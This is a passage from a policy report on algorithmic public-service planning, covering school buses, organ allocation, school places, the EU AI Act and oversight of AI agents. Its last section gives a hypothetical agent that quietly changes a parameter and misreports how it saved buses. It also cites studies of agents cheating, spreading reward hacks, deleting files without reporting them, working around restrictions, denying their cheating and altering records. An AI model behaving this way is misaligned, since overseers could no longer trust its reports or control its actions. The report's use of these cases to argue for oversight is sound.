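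Lawsuits work best when a public body has broken the law or its own rules, and one person's case can then help many others. A single teacher's claim led Italy's highest civil court to reject the ministry's rule on substitute posts, although this took almost four years. In the 2019 case about teacher transfers, some of the teachers had already moved by other means, and their side asked the court to release them from the case. The Consiglio di Stato refused because the dispute was about whether the whole procedure was lawful. Courts are less suited to deciding how much weight a rule should give to competing aims. A judge could tell the kidney network that a rule discriminated by age, but could hardly say how many life-years a fairer rule was worth.

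The collective routes differed mainly in whether they could produce a new plan. Dutch train crews got new rules because they could stop the trains and their works council had analysts to test its proposals. The effect of public comment depended on how seriously the authority took it. The kidney network gave up its plan to maximize life-years after hearing from patients, among others, but British planners kept the five-year limit even though a patient group had warned them about it in 2015. Protest was the fastest route, but in Boston it only blocked the plan. When the superintendent withdrew the new start times, he promised a schedule for future years that was "grounded in equity", in a statement published by WHDH. The district did not overhaul the schedule in the next two years, and the teenagers who would have gained a later start did not get one.

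### What checks could have caught

Before launch, auditors can examine a system's inputs or test it on past records and invented cases. Once it is running, they can monitor its results.

| Fault | Check of inputs | Test or simulation before launch | Monitoring of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston: very early starts for young children | No | Yes, by listing each school's change | Plan withdrawn first |
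| Louisville: too little time for stops and delays | Yes, by timing buses | Only with realistic times | Yes, on the first morning |
| Dutch railways: the same few lines all year | No | Yes, by counting each crew's lines over months | Yes |
| London: wrong vehicle records | Partly | Yes, with a trial at full load | Yes, within hours |
| US kidneys: race adjustment | Only by questioning the equation | No, if it uses the same estimates | Not from the waiting list alone |
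| UK livers: low scores for younger patients | No | Yes, by changing only the patient's age | Only if it reports results by age |
| UK livers: longer predicted survival with cancer | No | Yes, by adding cancer to the same record | Yes, but it took years |
| Gothenburg: straight-line distances | Yes | Yes, by listing walks over the limit | Only after children had lost places |
| Italy: substitutes passed over | No | Yes, with one invented teacher | Yes, but the ministry thought the rule lawful |

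Tests before launch look best in these cases, partly because hindsight shows what to test for. But several would have been easy even for someone who did not know which fault to look for. For example, running the same invented patient through the liver program with and without cancer is a routine way to test a formula.

Simulations repeat any error in their inputs, so they do not replace checking those inputs. After Louisville's audit criticized AlphaRoute's changes to the district's input values, the company told WHAS11 that the district had directed the changes. A signed list of the final values would have settled who chose them, and drivers could have compared it with their own experience.

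Monitoring detects only the problems it is set up to measure. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) credits the liver scheme's monitoring with prompting the change for cancer patients, but asks whether it worked. For school buses, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report of the New York City Department of Education’s Oversight* found that the department relied mainly on investigating individual complaints and did not systematically use its GPS and complaint data to find bad companies or routes. A department that works this way can answer every complaint about a late bus without noticing that the same route is late every week.

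Audits after a failure had the fullest records to work from but came too late for many of the people affected. London's inquiry took three months, Louisville's audit more than seven, and Gothenburg's almost eleven. By the time Gothenburg's auditors reported, Charlotta Kronblad had already lost in the lower court for lack of proof. Late audits also become part of disputes over blame. Clark (2024) reports that Louisville's auditors defended their criticism of AlphaRoute by pointing out that the district had since cut buses for magnet schools. They doubted the district would have taken such a drastic step if the company's bell times and routes had played no part in the failure. The cut is weak evidence against the company, because the district was also short of drivers.

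FEPS's book on algorithms in government proposes a permanent profession of algorithm auditors, modeled on company auditors, to confirm that an algorithm does what its owner says "and nothing else". Such auditors would probably have caught Gothenburg's error, since the city had promised to measure walking routes. They might have passed the liver score's five-year limit, because the program applied it as its designers intended.

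### Organized objectors, money and time

The outcomes may have depended less on explanations and appeals than on who objected, how far a plan could be changed to accommodate them, and when people found out about it.

Organized groups did well in several cases. The Dutch crews had unions, and Gilda could afford lawyers and engineers. Ito describes a photograph of Boston's protest in which the crowd is nearly all white, which suggests that protest does not represent everyone equally. But organization alone was not enough. Seven British charities were still asking for changes to the liver score in 2025, and Kronblad, a former lawyer with research colleagues, lost in every court.

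Spare money or capacity made concessions easier. Netherlands Railways could give up part of its saving for schedules crews would accept. Gothenburg refused many transfers because the schools were full. Kidneys are scarce, so when some patients received credit for lost waiting time, others moved down the list.

Boston released its timetable nine months before it was due to start, according to The Regulatory Review. That left little time to arrange childcare, but enough to cancel the plan. Louisville's leaders had their list of schools with late buses only days before schools opened. In the Italian substitute teacher case, the school year ended before the first court ruled, so the teacher could get compensation but not the job.

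Eight cases are too few to separate these influences, especially since the Dutch crews had a strong union, a company with savings to share, and over a year to negotiate. The Gothenburg challenges are more closely matched, because they involved the same city and the same administrative court. Kronblad lost her 2020 case without ever seeing how the program worked. In 2024, the city told the court how it had ranked the children, and two families then won, about three months after the placements. Disclosure probably helped them, but they were also asking for less, since each family challenged one placement and Kronblad had wanted the court to annul them all.

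## What the law now requires

The Dutch train crews, the Gothenburg parents and the Italian teachers relied mainly on law written for human managers and officials. The European Union has since passed a law about the software itself, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and imposes heavy duties for uses it lists as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must test them, check their data, control their risks and design them so that people can oversee them. Before using such a system, a public body must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. It must also tell people that the system helps make decisions about them.

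These duties would have helped in Gothenburg. Parents would have known the city was using a program, and testing it against the city's rule on walking distances would have shown that it measured in straight lines. The duties would probably have done less for Italy's substitute teachers, because the software did what the ministry wanted. The duties also apply only if the use is on the list and the program counts as AI.

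### Which uses are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for each entry on the list, and some closely resemble the cases. One is municipal software that assigns pupils to schools by home address, catchment area, capacity and siblings. Another assigns posts to teachers or doctors who have passed a competitive exam, using their scores, preferences and seniority. The table applies the draft to all the systems in the cases, as if each were in the EU and counted as AI.

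| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| School bus routes and start times | Probably not | No entry covers them |
| Train crew shifts | Depends on the data and the effect | Neutral task allocation is outside, major changes to working hours are inside |
| Ambulance dispatch and prompts during calls | Yes | The list names emergency dispatch and the evaluation of calls |
| Choosing fire companies to close | Probably not | This is long-term planning, not dispatch |
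| Kidney and liver ranking | Probably | The list covers access to public healthcare |
| School places | Yes | The list names assignment to schools |
| Teaching posts | Yes | The draft gives this as an example |

The Commission's examples in this area include software that rations home-care hours among eligible people. They do not include organ ranking, but organ scores are used to allocate a scarcer resource in much the same way.

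Gothenburg told the court that its program had only supported decisions by staff. That argument would not remove the program from the act's high-risk list, because classification depends on a system's purpose, not on whether an official signs the result. Suppliers can claim an exemption for software that does only narrow or preparatory work, unless it profiles people. The Commission treats the school example as profiling. The 2026 amendments to the act keep the requirement to register exempted systems in an EU database (Council of the European Union, 2026).

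The same approach applies to the kind of software that Copenhagen tested and Seattle uses. A program that analyzes emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition is high-risk even if the dispatcher decides what to do, but one that only transcribes the call is not.

The line between high-risk and other programs is less clear for work schedules. The Commission's example of a high-risk scheduler gives the most important shifts to workers with good ratings and few refusals. The high-risk list's entry on task allocation does not cover a program that considers only neutral facts, such as availability, qualifications or distance from the job. The Dutch railway's program divided work among depots and would mostly count as neutral. The list separately covers decisions on the terms of employment, including significant changes to regular working hours. But the "circles around the church"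 mainly changed which lines crews worked, and the Commission might well regard that as ordinary management, even though it caused a strike.

School buses are the largest omission. The entry on road traffic covers only safety components, and the draft excludes software that only analyzes traffic to improve its flow. The entry on essential public services covers who is eligible and what they receive. It might apply to a program that decided which Louisville children lost their bus, although the draft doesn't mention school transport. It would be harder to apply to the routes that got some children home at nearly 10 p.m.

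### Whether an optimizer counts as AI

The act defines an AI system, in part, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Commission published draft guidelines on this definition on February 6, 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025).

 

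The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a later version of the same text, give grounds both for counting optimization programs as AI and for excluding them. They list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make a program AI. They also give minimizing a cost function as an example of an AI system's objective, and Boston's planners used a cost function to choose start times. But they exclude systems that improve, speed up or approximate well-established optimization methods, even if those systems use machine learning. They also exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people, and classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb and trial-and-error methods that find good solutions without learning from data.

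The AI system definition guidelines exclude, for example, a system that predicts demand on a satellite network and divides bandwidth and power accordingly. A program that predicted how many children would ride and assigned buses accordingly would look much the same. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* points out the mismatch between excluding such systems and treating the optimization of a cost function as a possible AI objective.

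On this reading, Boston's local search is probably a classical heuristic, and London's 1992 rule of sending the nearest ambulance was written by people. The Copenhagen model learned from data and is much more clearly AI. Gothenburg's program is the hardest to classify. It resembles the European Commission's example of high-risk school assignment, but nothing in that example requires learning, and the Commission stresses in the same draft that not every automated decision system is an AI system. A city with a simple program could therefore argue that the act does not apply. Neither set of guidelines is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

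The definition matters because many of the faults in the cases had nothing to do with machine learning. Straight-line distances, short stopping times and a rule that skipped substitute teachers can all cause harm in very simple software. A law that covers only sophisticated programs will miss some of the systems that are easiest to check.

### Later deadlines

The high-risk duties for the listed uses were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on July 27, moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, such as some medical devices, the duties now start on August 2, 2028.

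Part of the reason was that suppliers lacked technical standards to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

Systems already in use are generally exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. But those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, according to the Commission's draft. If Gothenburg had kept its 2020 program and the act covered it, the city could have had until 2030, ten years after the faulty placements, to comply. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines on high-risk uses by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

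### The right to an explanation

EU data protection law already applies, whether or not a program counts as AI. People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about an Austrian woman who could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check.

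The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain personal data equal weight. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the score it disclosed indicated very good credit, although she had been turned down because of the actual assessment. An Austrian court had ruled in 2019 that the company owed her a better explanation, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling.

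The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the February 2025 judgment, sets out what the woman assessed was entitled to know. The company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she can see.

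This last step could help in disputes over scarce places. In the invented Gothenburg example, Omar lost his school place because the program had assigned Elsa, a girl his parents had never heard of, to the wrong school. A judge could examine Elsa's data without disclosing it to Omar's parents. But the right concerns how a system used the applicant's own data, so his parents might still struggle to get an explanation that depends on Elsa's.

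The right fits a liver transplant score better than a school bus plan, because a child's long ride often results from the district's weights rather than the child's data. A bus route may also not affect a child significantly enough for the right to apply.

Public bodies can argue that an official made the decision. The EU Court of Justice limited this defense in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The AI Act will add a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, even when a person makes the final choice.

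### Spain orders the release of code

In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a nonprofit that investigates public institutions, had found that the program rejected some eligible people, and had asked for the code in 2018. Lower courts accepted the government's objections about intellectual property and security. The Supreme Court held that these did not justify withholding the code, given the public interest in checking software that affects people's rights.

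The Spanish and EU rulings are compatible because thousands of lines of code may not help a customer understand a refusal, but an organization with programmers can use them to find an error that affects everyone. BOSCO also suits this kind of check because each household's result, unlike an Italian teacher's posting, depends only on its own circumstances and the eligibility rules.

A similar right to see the code would have helped Charlotta Kronblad, who lost her case in Gothenburg because she had to prove what the program did. It would not have helped her quickly, since Civio waited about seven years. Italian courts require public bodies to justify their automated decisions, which gives people a remedy even if they cannot read the code.

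### Britain, Canada and the United States

British central government departments, and many of the public agencies that deliver services, must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. Local councils are encouraged to do so but not required. A record describes a tool's purpose, its data, how staff use it and how people can appeal. A record for the liver score would help most if it stated plainly that the models count only five years of life.

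The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's limits on fully automated decisions, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. When a fully automated decision significantly affects people, they must be able to learn about it, comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. In liver allocation, surgeons decide whether to accept an organ but cannot change a patient's rank, so whether the safeguards apply could depend on which step counts as the decision. The earlier law had similar safeguards, but Sarah Meredith still found that she could not appeal against her score.

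Canada's federal directive covers rule-based systems as well as AI, so it avoids much of the EU's difficulty with definitions. Before using a system, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels, and systems at the higher levels need more review and human involvement. This process might well have caught an error like Gothenburg's, but the directive applies only to federal institutions, and provinces and local bodies run most schools and ambulance services.

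An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. The memorandum generally does not bind school districts or city fire departments, so it would not have applied to Boston, Louisville or Seattle.

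Rules about a particular service can matter more than rules about AI. A federal regulation prohibits allocating organs for transplant based on where a patient lives, except as far as medical and practical reasons require. This gave Miriam Holman grounds to challenge the lung allocation zones without showing any fault in the software.

### A rule about late pickups

American disability law has regulated paratransit routing by its results since the early 1990s. Transit agencies that run ordinary bus or rail routes must usually offer paratransit, a door-to-door or curb-to-curb service, to people whose disabilities prevent them from using those routes. Agencies often plan these shared trips with software that must solve much the same problem as school bus routing.

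The Department of Transportation's regulation forbids agencies from limiting the service through waiting lists or caps on the number of trips. It also forbids operating patterns that significantly limit the service, including substantial numbers of very late pickups, refused or missed trips, and excessively long rides. Problems beyond the agency's control, such as unexpected traffic, do not count.

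The Federal Transit Administration, which enforces the rule, judges the length of a paratransit ride against the same trip on ordinary transit, including walking, waiting and transfers. Suppose a trip takes 50 minutes by ordinary bus and the paratransit van regularly takes 110. The transit agency cannot defend the longer rides by showing that its software found the cheapest plan or that the plan obeyed a two-hour limit. To show that the rides are too long, the rider does not need to know the software's objective, its weights or the seconds it allows per stop.

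Federal reviewers examine most large transit agencies every three years and review some agencies' paratransit service in more detail. In the detailed reviews, they compare scheduled and actual times for samples of trips, examine refused trips, and talk to riders and staff. An agency that falls short must correct the problem and can ultimately lose federal money. Riders can also complain to the government or sue. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that the transit authority in Rochester, New York, had to plan to meet all demand for next-day trips, although a small number of refusals would not break the rule.

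The regulation does not define how many late pickups are "substantial", so the threshold is open to dispute. Reviewers depend partly on the agency's own records, and an acceptable average can hide one rider whose van is late every day, as Boston's average hid the late bus to the Curley School. But riders can collect useful evidence by keeping a diary of pickup times, as parents in Louisville could have done.

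This rule does not cover public school buses, because Congress excluded them from this part of the law. A similar standard for school buses would have made the district responsible for continuing late arrivals, no matter who chose the stopping times. It would also have cost money, since an agency that cannot refuse trips or lengthen rides may have to pay for more vehicles and drivers. No budget can guarantee everyone a timely kidney or liver transplant, so the law still has to deal with how patients are ranked.

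## What the cases imply for AI agents that run operations

The American paratransit rule is based on late pickups and long rides, so it would work the same if no human had planned the trips. Many other safeguards in these cases depended on a planner who could answer questions about the plan. An AI agent, which is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself, could take over most of that planner's work. It could gather addresses and driving times, write the optimization model, set the parameters, run the solver and send the routes to the drivers.

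An agent that runs operations may use the same solver as before, but fewer people see the choices made around it. In Louisville, the district and AlphaRoute had to exchange a spreadsheet, and auditors later found two different stopping times in it. An agent that did both sides' work would not need the spreadsheet, so auditors might not have that record. It could also produce a new plan every night, which would leave no obvious moment for a board to approve one.

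None of the eight cases involved an AI agent that runs operations. The closest public examples are in emergency call centers. Seattle's prompts to dispatchers and New Orleans's screening of duplicate crash calls are in use, while the Massachusetts center had only announced a plan to use AI for non-emergency calls. None of these tools writes an optimization model or plans a whole service. The conclusions below about agents that do this work are therefore inferences from the cases and from tests of AI models in other settings.

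### Writing the optimization model

Researchers have tested whether language models, the AI models behind most agents, can turn a written problem into a program that a solver can run. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) made the task more like a planner's job. It moved the numbers in 1,126 problems from existing test sets out of the text and into data tables. Some tables had irrelevant columns. In other versions, the model had to calculate a parameter from related figures or predict it from past values.

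Each model had one attempt per problem. A program that failed to run scored zero, and one that ran lost points in proportion to the error in its objective value. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the test, averaged 0.70 to 0.85 on the three sets of problems when the tables contained every parameter. When it had to calculate some of them, it averaged 0.50 to 0.61. In the prediction tasks, supplying the correct forecasts did not eliminate this drop in scores, because models often failed to put the numbers into the program correctly.

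This scoring gives near misses most of the credit. If a district needs 15 buses and a faulty program finds a plan with 13, the program scores 1 − 2/15, or 0.87. Across all the models and methods, only 22% of programs got the exact value when the tables contained every parameter, and 8% when some parameters had to be calculated. Those averages include small models that rarely produced a working program. Newer models would probably do better, and so would an agent that could read the solver's error messages and try again.

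But error messages help with only some mistakes. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports that pure coding errors account for 21% to 31% of failures. Most of the other failed programs run normally but solve the wrong problem. In one set of tests, the solver found a feasible plan for 91.1% of the programs written by the model DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 0.5% of those programs were correct.

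Many errors occur in the constraints. *SemOPT* (2026) classifies 40 errors that remained after its own repair method. Three were in the solver code and 28 were in the mathematical model, most often in the constraints, because problem descriptions leave many requirements unstated. People also leave out requirements, as the Boston team did with the promised exceptions for medically fragile students.

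Reviewers cannot assume that a program is correct because its answer looks right. *OptArgus* (2026) reports that a small model wrote 76 programs that gave the correct objective value, and 11 of them still had structural errors. A faulty program may also look mostly sound. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) examined 100 wrong formulations by another small model and found that, on average, only a third of the variables, constraints and objectives were wrong.

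An agent that gathers its own data also has to notice when the data are bad. *RITE* (2026) tested ten models on online shopping tasks in which a software tool sometimes returned wrong information without an error message. The best model noticed the problem about a third of the time. Success rates were 72% to 83% with correct data and 28% to 40% with wrong data. Dispatching is a different task, but London's system failed largely because it accepted wrong vehicle records that looked correct.

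### Two buses saved

Suppose a district runs 15 school buses. Each bus makes three runs in a morning, each to a different school, and each round of runs covers 360 stops. A run may last at most 60 minutes. Driving takes 36 minutes, which leaves time for 24 one-minute stops per bus, so the 15 buses can cover exactly 360.

The transport director tells an agent to save two buses. The agent finds 12 stops per round that no child uses and, with the director's approval, deletes them. It also changes the assumed stopping time from 60 seconds to 50. Under the new assumption, a bus can make up to 28 stops, so 13 buses are enough for the remaining 348. Most buses make 27 stops, in a planned time of 58 minutes 30 seconds. The plan meets every constraint in the solver, and the agent reports that it saved two buses by removing unused stops and improving the routes.

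If stops take 60 seconds, a run with 27 of them lasts 63 minutes, which is 4 minutes 30 seconds longer than planned. A bus that cannot make up the time is 13 minutes 30 seconds behind after its third run. If it was due at the third school 5 minutes before the bell, the children arrive 8 minutes 30 seconds after the bell.

A parameter-change log would reveal the problem before the first morning.

| Input | Old value | New value | Evidence | Approved by | Buses needed with this change alone |
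|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops per round | 360 | 348 | Rider counts | Transport director | 15 |
| Seconds per stop | 60 | 50 | None | Nobody | 13 |

To fill in the last column, someone reruns the solver with one change at a time. Deleting the unused stops saves nothing, because 14 buses can make only 336 stops at 60 seconds each. The whole saving comes from the ten-second change that nobody approved. The log should also record when each change happened and whether a person or the agent made it.

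A log cannot stop a hurried official from approving 50 seconds per stop, so the district needs a test that uses neither the agent's program nor its figures. A separate program could take actual stopping times from the buses' GPS records and recalculate every run. If stops average 60 seconds, it would find runs of 63 minutes and reject the plan. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of a business agent, gives the general reason for a separate check: the process that creates a defect often cannot detect it.

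Some automated tests would miss this error. ReLoop, for example, changes a parameter and checks whether the result changes. If it doesn't, the program is probably missing a constraint. The agent's program would pass because changing the stopping time changes the number of buses, but the test doesn't check whether 50 is the right value. ReLoop is also unreliable at finding faulty constraints. In a study of 3,034 problems, *ORSMT* (2026) reports that ReLoop passed 1,090 of 1,114 programs that allowed plans the problem forbade.

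The method in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) is better suited to this case. It starts with a table that links each number to its role in the problem, and requires every number to appear in the problem's written description. If the district's description gives 60 seconds, a table with 50 fails. The method would have helped less in Louisville, where the district's own answer, "60 seconds?", was tentative.

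The director could still save the two buses openly. With stops of 60 seconds, the 13-bus plan needs a limit of 63 minutes and a timetable that leaves room for the longer runs. A school board might well accept three more minutes on the bus in exchange for two fewer buses. The agent hid that choice from the board by changing the stopping time.

### How agents behave when they have a target

The agent in this example may not have meant to deceive anyone, and human planners can shorten a stopping time too. But agents do sometimes reach a target by improper means, and the rate varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, among other things. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and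 Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was using and did not report it.

Even the lowest of these rates could matter in daily operations. If an agent made a new plan on each of 180 school days, with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating each time, the chance of at least one bad plan in the year would be about 76%. A 20-day trial would have an 85% chance of including no bad plans. The true rate for bus planning could be much higher or lower, since it depends on the model and on how hard the target is to reach honestly.

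*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. This suggests that a public body should hide some of its tests from the agent. It should perhaps also hide the change log from other agents, because they could copy a rejected shortcut from it.

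Some of the evidence comes from outside artificial tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude worked around restrictions to reach data, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a Claude model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. A false entry in a live dispatch system could do more harm, which is a reason to give an agent permission to draft changes before giving it permission to make them.

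An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Researchers at Anthropic have also documented agents altering records, so the log of an agent's actions has to be kept where the agent cannot edit it. Reviewing everything an agent did can still miss cheating. The American standards agency NIST searched past test runs for cheating with an AI tool and human reviewers, and warns that it may have missed some. A list of the parameters the agent changed is much shorter and probably easier to check.

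### Which lessons carry over

The table gives inferences from the eight cases and the tests above.

| Lesson | With an agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the rules | Weakens | The agent can rewrite the program after publication |
| Show trade-offs before adoption | Carries over | Alternative plans become cheaper to produce |
| Let staff override the system | Weakens, or fails if changes take effect at once | Staff may lack the time or knowledge to object |
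| Launch in stages | Carries over | Each major change to the agent needs a new trial |
| Keep logs | Carries over and matters more | The agent may leave no other usable record of its choices |
| Monitor outcomes | Carries over | A late bus is late whoever planned its route |
| Repair past errors | Carries over with good records | Staff need the old program and data to recalculate results |

Published rules can become useful again if the public body separates writing the program from running it. For example, an agent could draft a school placement program that follows Stockholm's relative proximity rule. The city would then test that version, publish its rules and lock it until the placements were complete. The agent could suggest improvements for the following year. The city would lose some flexibility, but school placement happens once a year, so the program does not need to change overnight.

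Staff override is hardest where plans must change quickly, as in dispatching and responding to late buses. If an agent takes over the routine work, staff may lose practice as well as the kind of information London's allocators lost in 1992. Louisville's coordinators needed 35 days of work to repair one set of routes, and an agent that issued new routes each night would leave them only a few hours. Limiting how much the agent may change without approval would help more than a general right to overrule it. The district could, for instance, let the agent move a stop by 100 meters but not change a stopping time.

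The London inquiry's advice on introducing systems in stages is easy to apply to AI agents. An agent could first prepare data for human planners, then propose plans, and only later change live routes within set limits. Approval at any stage shouldn't be permanent, because the supplier may replace the underlying model.

Outcome monitoring carries over best to AI agents, provided the agent does not control the measurements. If an agent's target is to have 95% of buses on time, arrival times should come from GPS records that it cannot edit, and punctuality should be reported separately for each route.

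Repair may be easier than expected. The American kidney network did it with a known formula and old blood tests. The optimization program that the agent wrote is ordinary software, so if the district saves it with its data and settings, staff can rerun it years later with 60 seconds instead of 50 and see which children would have had a different route. This doesn't require reproducing the agent's reasons for choosing 50 seconds, which the district may never be able to do, especially after the supplier has retired the model.

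### A rerun for every objector

Agents could also make public bodies easier to challenge. In Boston, an agent could have rerun the plan with an 8:30 start for the Henderson School, and done the same for every other school that asked.

Researchers have built much of what this would require. *OptiChat* (2025) describes a system that lets people question an optimization model in ordinary language. If someone asks why the plan leaves out an alternative, the system runs much the same test that Demeulemeester and colleagues propose for complaints, then explains the difference. *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models* (2025) covers more complicated questions about how changes to constraints or parameters would alter a plan.

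Language models often explain schedules wrongly on their own. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) describes a method in which conventional software first works out which constraints matter to the user's question and how they are connected, and a language model then turns this into text. On two scheduling problems, the method made explanations more complete and readable, and in most cases produced them in real time.

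The runs could take little computing time. If each of Gothenburg's 875 appeals had needed a ten-minute run, four computers could have finished them in a weekend. If hundreds of runs showed children with walks above the city's limit, officials could also see that the fault lay in the distances rather than in one family's case. That would turn individual appeals into a check on the whole system, which the city's appeals process never provided.

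This is a strong argument for using agents to explain plans, but with 50 seconds per stop, the agent in the bus example would give every objector a precise but wrong answer. Because users can ask about anything, OptiChat also relies on a language model to write new code for "why not" questions, and its explanations can therefore contain the kinds of error found in the formulation tests. The public body would need to check the parameters first and have human analysts repeat a sample of the reruns.

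Even if reruns were easy, someone with authority would have to choose between the Henderson and whichever school had to move instead. If the agent also made that choice, it would be judging complaints about its own plan.

Objectors might benefit more from having their own agent. It could help parents or patients who cannot afford consultants, as consultants helped the Dutch works council. If a district published its model with data that did not identify children, a parents' group could have an agent look for a better plan. But bus stops can reveal where a child lives, so instead of publishing the data, the district might have to let the group run its agent inside a secure system.

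### What guidance asks for

Governments have begun to issue guidance on agents, and much of it fits these lessons. Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organizations to limit an agent's access to tools and data, require human approval at significant checkpoints, and test and monitor the agent. The British government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. Both ask organizations to decide where human control is needed, which goes beyond simply having a human in the loop.

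The bus example suggests that an official needs to approve the stopping time before the solver runs, with the GPS measurements at hand. If the checkpoint came just before the agent sent the routes to drivers, the official would see 13 buses, no run over 60 minutes and a solver's confirmation that the plan met every constraint, and would have little reason to refuse. Any other parameter, weight or constraint that can change who gets a worse result needs the same early approval.
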